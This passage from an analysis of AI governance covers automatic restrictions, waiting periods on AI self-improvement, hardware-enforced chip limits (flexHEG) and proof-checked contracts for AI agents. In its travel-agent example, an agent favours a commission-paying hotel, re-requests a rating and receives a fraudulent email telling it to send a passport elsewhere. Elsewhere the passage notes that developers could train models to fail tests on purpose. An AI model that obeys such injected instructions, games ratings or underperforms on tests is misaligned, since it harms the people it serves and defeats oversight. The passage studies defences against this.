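But requiring a developer to prove that a model has no dangerous abilities amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove that, just as no drug company can prove that a medicine has no rare side effects. The clause must therefore specify how much evidence is enough, as the pass mark of one success in sixty does. It can also require less evidence for a milder consequence. Extra safeguards on a model that turns out to be harmless do its developer relatively little harm, so doubt alone can justify them, as it did for Claude Opus 4. A halt to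 training does far more harm, and a developer is unlikely to sign a clause that allows one unless it also specifies what evidence would end the halt.

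## Making a restriction take effect without a new decision

A developer that signs a clause with a clear threshold can still escape it if someone has to decide whether to act once a model crosses that threshold. By then customers are waiting for the model, and whoever stops it must justify a certain loss to avoid an uncertain danger. Regulators face this pressure too. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

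An automatic restriction is decided in advance, before anyone knows whose product it will stop. For example, a rule could have required the FAA to ground any type of aircraft once the agency's own estimate of future crashes passed a set number. Officials would still have had to carry out the rule, but with no authority to weigh the airlines' losses against it.

### From trigger to consequence

In the specimen clause on biological weapons, a laboratory counts how many of sixty novices complete a set of tasks. The restriction takes effect only once the laboratory has reported the count to a body with power over the model and that body has applied the restriction. The developer can delay the report by being slow to hand over the model, and the regulator can delay the restriction by asking for another trial. A drafter can use defaults to keep these choices from postponing the restriction. If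 there is no result by the due date, the model is treated as having crossed the threshold. If the laboratory files a count that crosses the threshold, the restriction begins a fixed number of hours later.

The clause must also settle how the restriction ends. An end date is hard to manipulate, but the danger may not have passed by then. Requiring proof of safety ties the restriction to the danger, but somebody has to judge the proof. If only a vote can end the restriction, it lasts as long as the voters disagree. The snapback in the Iran deal restored sanctions in this way.

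A developer also needs a way to contest a mistaken result. Every developer will appeal if doing so suspends the restriction, but if the restriction stands until a slow tribunal rules, a company could lose its place in the market because of a mistake. In emergencies, an American federal judge can order someone to stop doing something without hearing their side, but the order normally expires within 14 days, and a longer one requires a hearing. An AI rule could likewise impose a short halt automatically and require the regulator to justify a longer one.

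### Stock-market trading halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic restrictions for decades. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, and the following year the exchanges adopted "circuit breakers", rules that stop all trading after a large fall. The pause is meant to give investors time to find out what has happened and to let buyers come forward.

The first stock-market circuit breakers set their thresholds in index points. In 1988 a fall of 250 points was about 12% of the Dow. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was only 4.5%. A fall that month stopped trading twice in one afternoon, and the exchanges switched to percentages soon afterwards. Thresholds for AI can go out of date in the same way. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a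 critic of a draft law that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the critic puts today's frontier at about a hundred times that.

Under the current American rules, in force since 2013, the trigger is a fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Consequence |
|---|---|
| **7%** | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
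| **13%** | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| **20%** | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two thresholds apply only before 3:25 in the afternoon, and each can stop trading only once a day. Every exchange must stop at the same time, so nobody can gain by trading elsewhere. No official decides whether the fall is serious enough, and trading resumes after 15 minutes without anyone's permission.

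The index reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | When trading stopped | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| **9 March** | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| **12 March** | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| **16 March** | 9:30 a.m., as the market opened | −12.0% |
| **18 March** | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices closed below their level at the halt, so the pauses did not prevent further losses. But trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index's decline never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the rule had worked as intended, though the exchanges were judging their own rule.

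China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

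The Chinese thresholds were too low and too close together. The index had fallen by more than 5% on several days the previous summer, so the rule was bound to stop trading often. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, which gave them a strong reason to sell at once. In the United States the gap between the first two thresholds is six points, and even the second stops trading for only 15 minutes. But investors also sold because they were worried about a falling currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and Chinese shares went on falling that month without the circuit breaker.

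### Does a nearby threshold speed the rush towards it?

The magnet effect is the claim that a circuit breaker makes prices more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explained the logic in 1994. A trader who wants to sell today may lose the chance if the market closes, so the trader sells earlier as prices approach the threshold. Others do the same, and their sales push the price to the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, reaches a similar result with a later model. In that model, a circuit breaker also makes prices more volatile near the threshold.

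The evidence from real markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where a share's price could move by at most 7% a day. They found that prices accelerated clearly as they neared the upper limit but only weakly near the lower one, where panic should be strongest. The working group on March 2020 found no significant magnet effect. China's two closures fit the theory, but two days in a market that was already falling are too little evidence to confirm it. The effect probably depends on how long people expect the halt to last and how much they would lose by being caught in it.

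A magnet effect can occur only if the halt hurts those who have not yet acted. If every developer must stop training as soon as any one of them reaches a capability threshold, a developer that is behind has a reason to hurry, because the halt will keep it behind its rivals. If the restriction applies only to the model that crosses the threshold, developers gain nothing by hurrying and are more likely to stay just below it. An announced starting date can also cause a rush. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's AI chips, partly because they feared tighter American export rules, which came in October.

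### Whether silence means stop or go

A regulator may fail to answer because it is short of staff, cannot agree or is under political pressure. Under a fail-closed rule, activity stops unless permission is shown or renewed, even if the regulator does not answer.

American drug law has used both defaults. Under the law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government objected. The maker of the sedative thalidomide applied in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate, and she had to keep returning the application as incomplete to stop approval from taking effect automatically. By the time the company withdrew it in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe malformations in thousands of babies. Congress changed the default that year, and new drugs have since needed the government's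 approval before going on sale.

Under the new default, useful drugs waited along with dangerous ones whenever the FDA was short of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the agency agreed to target dates for its decisions. A fail-closed rule for AI models would need similar funding, or models would be held up by a backlog of reviews.

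An expiry date does not always make a permit lapse automatically. American nuclear reactor licences expire, but an operator that applies for renewal early enough may keep running its reactor until the regulator decides. One reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, ran for about five years past its licence's expiry date. This exception protects operators from slow officials, but it also removes the pressure on anyone to decide. If an AI developer could keep using a model while its renewal was pending, even a weak application would keep the model running.

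Under American law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If the government asks for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after they supply it. When the wait ends, they may merge unless a court stops them.

### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, but it gave no rate and no way of measuring growth. The proposals of late 2026 are more specific, at least about what would trigger a limit.

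In June 2026 Amodei called for AI models to be safety-tested as aircraft are. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release if the model failed. Anthropic's accompanying framework covered companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The revenue or spending requirement would exempt most of the small companies that a low compute threshold alone would catch.

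Amodei's November essay proposes extending the power to block models to cover training and internal use. One of its five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Developers would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Alignment and security work would have narrow exemptions.

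Under Amodei's plan, the agency that sets capability thresholds would also specify the safeguards for each, and block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without them. Hot Air reports that he names a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology for this job, and that the agency could act without showing imminent danger. Congress would still have to decide whether a developer may proceed unless the agency blocks the model, or must wait for the agency's acceptance.

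The statement of 30 November by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, would clearly make stopping the default, since developers could enter each new tier of capability only after proving their safeguards. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far AI may surpass people, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes Altman calling this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. UA.News notes that the statement doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, which leaves it unclear who would enforce them.

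| Rule | What starts the restriction | If the authority does nothing | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US trading halt** | A 7% fall in the index | Trading resumes | 15 minutes |
| **US merger review** | Plans for a large merger | The merger may proceed | Usually 30 days |
| **US drug approval** | In force from the outset | The drug stays off the market | Proof of safety and effectiveness |
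| **Amodei's waiting period** | A significantly more capable model | The model may help build the next one | 60–90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| **OpenAI's tiers** | A model reaches the top of its tier | Capability stays at that level | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

Waits and tiers slow development in different ways. Suppose a developer needs three months to build each new generation. A wait of two and a half months raises the time per generation to five and a half months, whatever the state of the developer's safeguards. Under tiers, the developer can work on safeguards and capability at the same time. If the safeguards for the next tier take two months, the tiers add no delay. If they take a year, the developer can move up only one tier a year. Tiers therefore delay a developer only as long as the safeguards require, but somebody has to judge whether the proof of those safeguards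 is good enough. Once a wait has begun, it requires less judgement because people only have to count the days.

No law yet imposes either rule. The closest existing practice is Anthropic's own 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) contrasts it with the much longer wait that Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, but *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that he does not present the company's voluntary steps as permanent commitments.

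### How much a waiting period slows the loop

Suppose that each generation of models takes *C* days to develop, and that a developer must then wait *W* days before the new model can start work on its successor. The number of generations in a year is

365 / (*C* + *W*).

| Wait | 90-day development cycle | 10-day development cycle | Upper limit, however fast the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4.1 | 36.5 | None |
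| **14 days** | 3.5 | 15.2 | 26 |
| **75 days** | 2.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| **180 days** | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The 14-day wait removes about an eighth of the generations with a 90-day cycle and more than half with a 10-day cycle. The 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, removes 45% and 88% respectively. Because the wait is fixed, it takes up a larger share of the total time when the rest of the cycle is shorter. However small *C* becomes, the number of generations per year cannot exceed 365/*W*. A waiting period therefore slows a developer relatively little while people still do most of the work, and much more if AI takes over that work and the loop speeds up.

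Training each new generation of AI systems currently takes months. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists this as one of two main obstacles to runaway improvement, along with limited computing power for experiments. It still finds that the first systems able to automate AI development fully could create dramatically more advanced ones within months. If training became much faster, a legally required wait would keep some delay in the process.

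The formula overstates the effect of the wait because it assumes that research on the next model stops completely, when the developer would continue it with its staff and older models. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated the delay with a simulation of AI progress, assuming that the rule took effect in January 2027.

| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
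|---|---|---|
| **60–90 day wait** | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. The second delay is longer than the first, which would make sense if the wait recurs with every generation and generations come faster as AI does more of the research. In the same simulation, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

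The formula also treats every generation as an equal step. A developer that has to wait after each new model would probably save up its improvements and make fewer, larger jumps. This would remove some of the delay and make each new model differ more from the last one people had studied.

Some critics want a much longer wait. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called Amodei's periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests six months as a stopgap, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Such a pause has no end date, and the Swiss moratorium on genetically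 modified crops has lasted two decades, partly because the rules to replace it were never ready.

### Ways around the wait

Amodei would exempt safety and security work, and there are good reasons to. A developer that cannot use its best model to find security holes may leave them open to attackers whose own models are nearly as good. But safety work can also make models more capable. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on training models from human feedback, which helped turn text predictors into commercially successful chatbots. A developer could also label ordinary engineering as safety research. An exemption defined by purpose would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, because outsiders can rarely establish why someone did something. The law could instead list the permitted tasks and bar developers from using anything the new model produces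 in the next training run until the wait is over. Staff would still bring some ideas from this work to that run.

A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose that a model is "significantly" more capable if it scores 10% higher than its immediate predecessor. Eight improvements of 9% would then double the score (1.09⁸ ≈ 2) without triggering a wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would fix this, because the second 9% improvement would bring the total gain to almost 19% and trigger a wait. This loophole matters for Lifland's estimates because he assumes, generously as he says, that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

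Some improvements are better training algorithms rather than new models, and a developer can use them in its next training run immediately, whether a person or an AI discovered them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. A waiting period that covered only finished models would leave the use of such advances to the company's judgement.

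### False alarms

Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test detects 95% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 19 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false even though the test is right 95% of the time. If every alarm stopped a company's training for months, the rule would soon have powerful opponents, and most of the stoppages they complained about would be mistakes.

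Requiring several testers to agree reduces false alarms. If three testers with the same error rates work independently, and the restriction needs alarms from at least two of them, about seven safe models are flagged instead of 49, and nearly all 20 dangerous ones still are. If one alarm were enough, about 140 safe models would be flagged. The two-alarm rule works less well with real testers because they rely on similar benchmarks and tend to make the same mistakes.

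The first response to an alarm can also be mild. A mistaken trading halt wastes only 15 minutes, so exchanges can stop trading without checking whether the fall in prices was justified. An AI rule could begin by barring researchers and customers from using the model for two weeks while testers retest it, and halt training only if the second result is also positive. But the first response must still contain the danger in the meantime, and delaying a model's release for two weeks doesn't prevent thieves from stealing it.

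The opposite error is false reassurance, which Westover thinks is more likely. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He also argues that blocking only dangerous models acts too late, like a driver who first tests the brakes at the edge of a cliff. And if using a model more widely makes a block more likely, a company has a reason to keep it in-house and run fewer tests that might reveal danger. Fixed waits and limits on computing power avoid much of this because they don't depend on proof of danger, but they slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

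### Regulators who make mistakes

A regulator with the power to stop a company can misuse it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei's long discussion of aligning AI never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. Westover worries that complicated safety arguments give reviewers room to favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Hot Air alleges that the outside evaluators are too close to Anthropic's founders and funders to be independent. It documents little of this, but the objection would apply to any field whose few experts all know one another.

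Automatic rules reduce the scope for favouritism because officials can't choose which companies to stop. Some scope remains, because someone still sets the thresholds, picks the tests and grants extensions. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for any decision to block a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret rulings. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk is so immature. He still supports the power to block models, because the alternative is to let companies weigh the public's risk against their own profit.

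A rigid rule can fail in ways that an official would notice. China's circuit breaker worked as written, and the regulator was right to overrule it. It is hard to allow such overrides without bringing back the discretion that the automatic rule was meant to remove. One way is to let a named official suspend the rule for a few days, with published reasons, and to require a vote for any longer suspension. A developer that wanted an exception would then have to persuade people in public.

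### Rivals outside the rule

An American law would make every American frontier developer wait, so none would lose ground to another by obeying, but it would not bind Chinese developers. By Lifland's estimate, the 60–90 day wait would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That is between 30% and 80% of the American lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months. America would lose less of its lead than this if, as Westover argues, Chinese developers depend on following American work.

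Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No American lead is that long, so he thinks the United States would need an agreement with China. Westover adds that promising to stop later, once AI becomes dangerous, would do little to bring about an agreement, because other countries have no reason to believe the promise. A company is more convincing if it slows down now and visibly gives something up by doing so. A waiting period already in force would be some evidence of that willingness to slow down, if China could tell whether American companies were observing it.

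## Building restrictions into chips and software

If a company's own chips enforced its waiting period, rivals could check the chips instead of trusting the company. All frontier developers depend on a few AI chip makers, so a limit built into the chips would apply to almost every developer. Software can similarly restrict an AI agent if all the agent's actions have to pass through it.

### The parts of a flexHEG

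The most detailed design for building restrictions into chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a substitute for a human inspector, because rival states would struggle to agree on an inspector they all trust.

A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small second computer called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions reach the AI chip only through the guarantee processor, which can therefore monitor the chip's work and stop it. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that every party could search it for back doors.

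The guarantee processor uses a secret key to sign claims about what the chip has done. Anyone can check a signature, but nobody can forge one without the key. For example, three devices might contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to training a model, and each pass on a signed receipt for its share. Another device adds up the receipts and signs a claim that the model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the exact total or anything about the model's design. Proving that a developer has *not* trained some larger model is harder, because the receipts must account for all of its chips' time, including idle time.

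If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors in its walls trigger a response that wipes the key, so the device can no longer sign anything. A stricter version also destroys the AI chip.

The device must also update its firmware, the built-in software, regularly. For example, the guarantee processor stops the chip if three months pass without an update. Updates fix security flaws and can change the rules, but the device accepts only those signed by parties named in advance.

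### Reporting, binding oneself and shared rules

The same device can work in three ways.

| Configuration | Who chooses the rule | What the device does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting** | The owner, or a regulator that asks for a claim | Signs claims about use, but blocks nothing | When the owner stops reporting |
| **Binding commitment** | The owner | Blocks use that would break the rule, and proves to others that the rule is in force | On a date fixed at the start |
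| **Shared rules** | A group of states | Blocks use that would break the rules | When enough of the states sign a change |

Reporting only makes a breach easier to detect, so someone still has to punish it. The other two configurations make it impossible to break the rule, at least on the chips concerned. Even under shared rules, a state that can make chips could gradually leave the arrangement by producing chips without the restrictions.

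David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, wanted devices that enforced shared rules on their own, without reporting to any authority. Petrie and his colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think early versions probably can't do this, because a chip cannot observe its user's intentions and researchers cannot yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check. They therefore treat reporting as a full alternative to enforcement. A later section discusses who may set or change shared rules.

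### A binding commitment from agreement to expiry

Suppose two developers, A and B, each own 100,000 flexHEG chips. They agree that from 1 January to 30 June none of these chips will be used for a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, and they exchange lists of the chips. No developer has made such an agreement, but Petrie and colleagues describe most of the steps.

One developer has to go first, because it is hard to program one company's chips so that they are restricted only if another company's chips are too. Developers can reduce the risk of going first by taking turns. Developer A restricts 10,000 chips, then developer B checks the signed confirmations and restricts 10,000 of its own, and they repeat this until all the agreed chips are restricted. If B stops partway through, A has restricted at most 10,000 more chips than B.

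While the commitment is in force, the guarantee processors add up the operations behind each model and stop any run from exceeding the limit. A's directors can vote to abandon the policy, but their vote doesn't affect the chips. The device needs a clock that its owner can't adjust, or A could end the commitment early by moving the date forward.

The agreement also requires each developer to renew by 1 May, which extends the limit to 31 December. If A does not renew, its chips remain restricted for two more months, so before A is free to act, B learns that A probably intends to leave. B can decline to renew, prepare a large run of its own or try to change A's mind. Japan gave the other naval powers a longer warning in 1934, but only its own restraint kept it within the limits until the treaty ended. Under this agreement, the chips would enforce the limit throughout the notice period.

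Renewal has the same problem of who goes first. If B renewed all its chips in April and A then refused, B would stay bound six months longer than A. Renewing in small alternating batches avoids this.

If a chip's owner has not renewed the limit by 30 June, it expires that day. The chip then returns to normal use and can still sign a claim that it kept to the limit until then.

Rivals can agree to cancel a contract, but a commitment built into chips, with no early release, would hold even if both came to regret it. The advantage is that they couldn't agree to drop the rule and race, but they also couldn't drop it if it turned out to be a mistake.

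### Four rules that chips could enforce

| Rule | How the device would apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Expiring operating licence** | The chip runs, or runs large jobs, only with a current licence signed by an authority | Gives the authority an off switch |
| **Compute limit** | The processors count the operations behind each model and block any beyond the limit | A developer can combine several smaller models |
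| **Tests during training** | Training stops if the model misses a scheduled test or scores above a threshold | A developer can train the model to do badly on the test |
| **Locked weights** | The device encrypts a model's weights so that only approved devices can use them | One compromised device can release a copy |

Operating licences are designed to expire because the owner controls the cables into the data centre and could easily block an order to stop. If the owner blocks a licence renewal, the chip stops. If licences last 30 days, the authority can shut down an offender within 30 days by not renewing. Shorter licences would let the authority shut down offenders faster, but a breakdown at the licensing office would also stop honest owners sooner. To limit the damage, the device could always allow some harmless uses, such as work on small groups of chips or running approved models.

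The guarantee processor could run a test without showing the test to the developer or the model to the examiner. Petrie and colleagues report that a prototype of such a test, built on ordinary confidential computing, already exists. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail it, but Petrie and colleagues regard deliberate underperformance as an open problem.

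Locked weights could help enforce the waiting periods that Amodei proposes. A developer could encrypt a new model so that only its testing machines, not its research machines, could run it for the first 75 days. The devices would enforce the schedule, but they could not stop researchers from using what they learned on the testing machines.

These rules need different degrees of security. A developer would have to tamper with thousands of devices to evade a compute limit on a frontier training run, while a thief may need to tamper with only one to use a locked model. If breaking into an enclosure cost $50,000 a chip, removing the restrictions from a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion, but unlocking the stolen model would cost only $50,000.

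### Tampering and trust in the manufacturer

An enclosure can either show that someone has opened it or disable the chip when opened. This matches Dafoe and colleagues' distinction between soft and hard commitments. A visible break lets an inspector impose a penalty later. But a developer that openly leaves an agreement won't care about leaving traces, so only an enclosure that disables the chip can secure a promise about the future.

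Manufacturers already sell such enclosures for the small processors that protect bank transactions and other secrets. AI chips are harder to enclose because, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out, their cooling and their fast connections to other chips have to pass through the enclosure. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They judge that a government could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they cannot estimate the cost per chip.

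Sensors also need power, so a device in storage depends on its battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests deriving the secret key from physical measurements of the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure would change the measurements and make the key unrecoverable, even with the power off.

The buyer also has to trust whoever made the device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over alleged back doors in a chip sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc would then have to trust only its own processor and the part that compares the outputs.

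Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad device in a compromised batch of 1,000, and a 99% chance in a batch of 5,000. This works well against a plan to free a whole data centre from its restrictions, but poorly against a plan to steal one model.

### Cost and the chips already in use

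Nobody has built a complete flexHEG, so its cost is unknown. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept a 1–2% rise in the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if leaders strongly backed the scheme.

Repairs could add to the cost, because technicians cannot open a sealed enclosure to replace a broken part without triggering the response. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 chips has about a 97% chance of losing at least one. A developer could install spare chips in each enclosure. It could instead seal each chip separately, but it would then need a different enclosure for every type of chip.

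Existing chips are a more serious obstacle, because developers could keep using them alongside new, restricted ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the device to all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

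Other options are quicker but less secure. A manufacturer could update the firmware of chips already in use, though outsiders would struggle to check what the new firmware did. A data centre could replace its network cards, which carry data between servers, with cards that double as guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne consider this promising because network cards already handle the traffic in a large training run, and because Amazon uses special network cards as a security barrier. The server would still need an enclosure to stop its owner from bypassing the cards.

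Neither option covers chips an owner keeps secret. A binding commitment on 100,000 listed chips does little to restrict a developer that has another 100,000 elsewhere or can rent them. Developers would therefore also need to account for their older chips, using verification methods that need no new hardware.

### What chips can do in late 2026

Confidential computing, which cloud companies already sell, encrypts data while a processor works on it and produces a signed record of which software was loaded. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only an early version for Nvidia's AI chips, and it was limited to a single server. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a version that covers a rack of 72 chips. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, two small companies, use the same technology to produce records of how a developer trained a model.

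Confidential computing can make these records difficult to fake, but it cannot make a developer use the software that produces them. It also protects poorly against an owner with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could extract the signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000.

A chip can also prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets customers track their chips, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate which country a chip was in. The software does not let Nvidia switch a chip off.

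A prototype of one part of a flexHEG infers what a chip is doing from precise measurements of its power use. The full combination of enclosure, guarantee processor and enforced rules exists only as a design. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large data centres by 2027.

American law has given manufacturers little reason to hurry. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required strict physical and digital security at some foreign data centres. Petrie and colleagues expected it to create demand for the technology, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that month, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and would have the government study further security features. As introduced, it would not require chips to enforce limits on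 training.

### Programs that read each other

Software can also solve a prisoner's dilemma without penalties, if each player acts through a program that can read the other's program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium. In the game between two developers, each could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, be careful. Otherwise, race."

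If both developers submit this program, both are careful and each get 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program races, and the one that switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain a wide range of other outcomes, including very unequal ones, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

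Comparing the programs' text is fragile because one extra space makes two equivalent programs count as different. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead. With a small probability, such as 1%, it is careful without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another, but after about 100 levels on average, one simulated program is careful without simulating further. Each level above copies that choice, so both programs are careful. Against a program that always races, Oesterheld's program is careful only 1% of the time.

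The theory assumes that each player sees the program that will act for the other, and that the program can't change afterwards. Confidential computing could provide some evidence of this by signing a record of the program a machine has loaded. But no frontier developer acts through a program simple enough for a rival to read.

### Smart contracts and escrow

A smart contract can hold money in escrow without a bank or a court. A buyer sends the payment to the program, which pays the seller when a stated condition is met and refunds the buyer if a deadline passes first. People have used smart contracts for about a decade, mostly to trade digital assets, because the blockchain itself records whether those assets have changed hands.

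A developer could place a bond in a smart contract and forfeit it for breaking a promise. The contract needs a reliable report of any breach, which a flexHEG could supply as a signed claim about a chip's use that the contract can check. The developer would also have to forfeit the bond if the required claims stopped arriving, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by withholding them. Nobody has yet connected a flexHEG to a smart contract in this way.

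A smart contract executes its code, even when the code doesn't do what its users intended. In 2016 someone exploited an error in the code of The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, to withdraw digital currency worth more than $50 million. Most users of the Ethereum blockchain then agreed to rewrite its records and return the money, so the system was easier to reverse than its supporters had claimed.

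### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends this kind of enforcement to AI agents that send documents, make bookings and spend money. The parties write their agreement as precise statements that a computer can check. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls every tool the agent can use. Before each action, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

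Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. The agent finds the proof, and the parties need to trust only the checker. They also don't have to list every permitted action in advance, because the agent may do anything it can prove is within the contract.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has these terms:

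- the agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees;
- it may send the passport only to the consulate;
- it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from an AI model and prompt that both parties chose in advance;
- the Airlock holds the agency's fee of €300, and releases it once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa granted;
- if the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

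The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock returns the recorded answer. The agent then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900. Later it reads a fraudulent email telling it to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that too, without having to detect the fraud. The Airlock also rejects a claim for the fee while the visa is pending. Once the visa arrives and the agent has booked every night, it can prove that it has finished, and the agency is paid without the family's approval.

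For each action, the proof must show that

*C*(*s′*) holds for every state *s′* that the action could produce.

Here *C* stands for the clauses of the contract. The proof must cover every starting point that fits what the agent can see, and every change that could happen while the Airlock checks the proof. After the €900 booking, for example, a second booking could add any charge up to its maximum price *a*. The agent must therefore prove that 900 + *a* ≤ 2,000, so it can book a room for up to €1,100.

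### What the theorems guarantee

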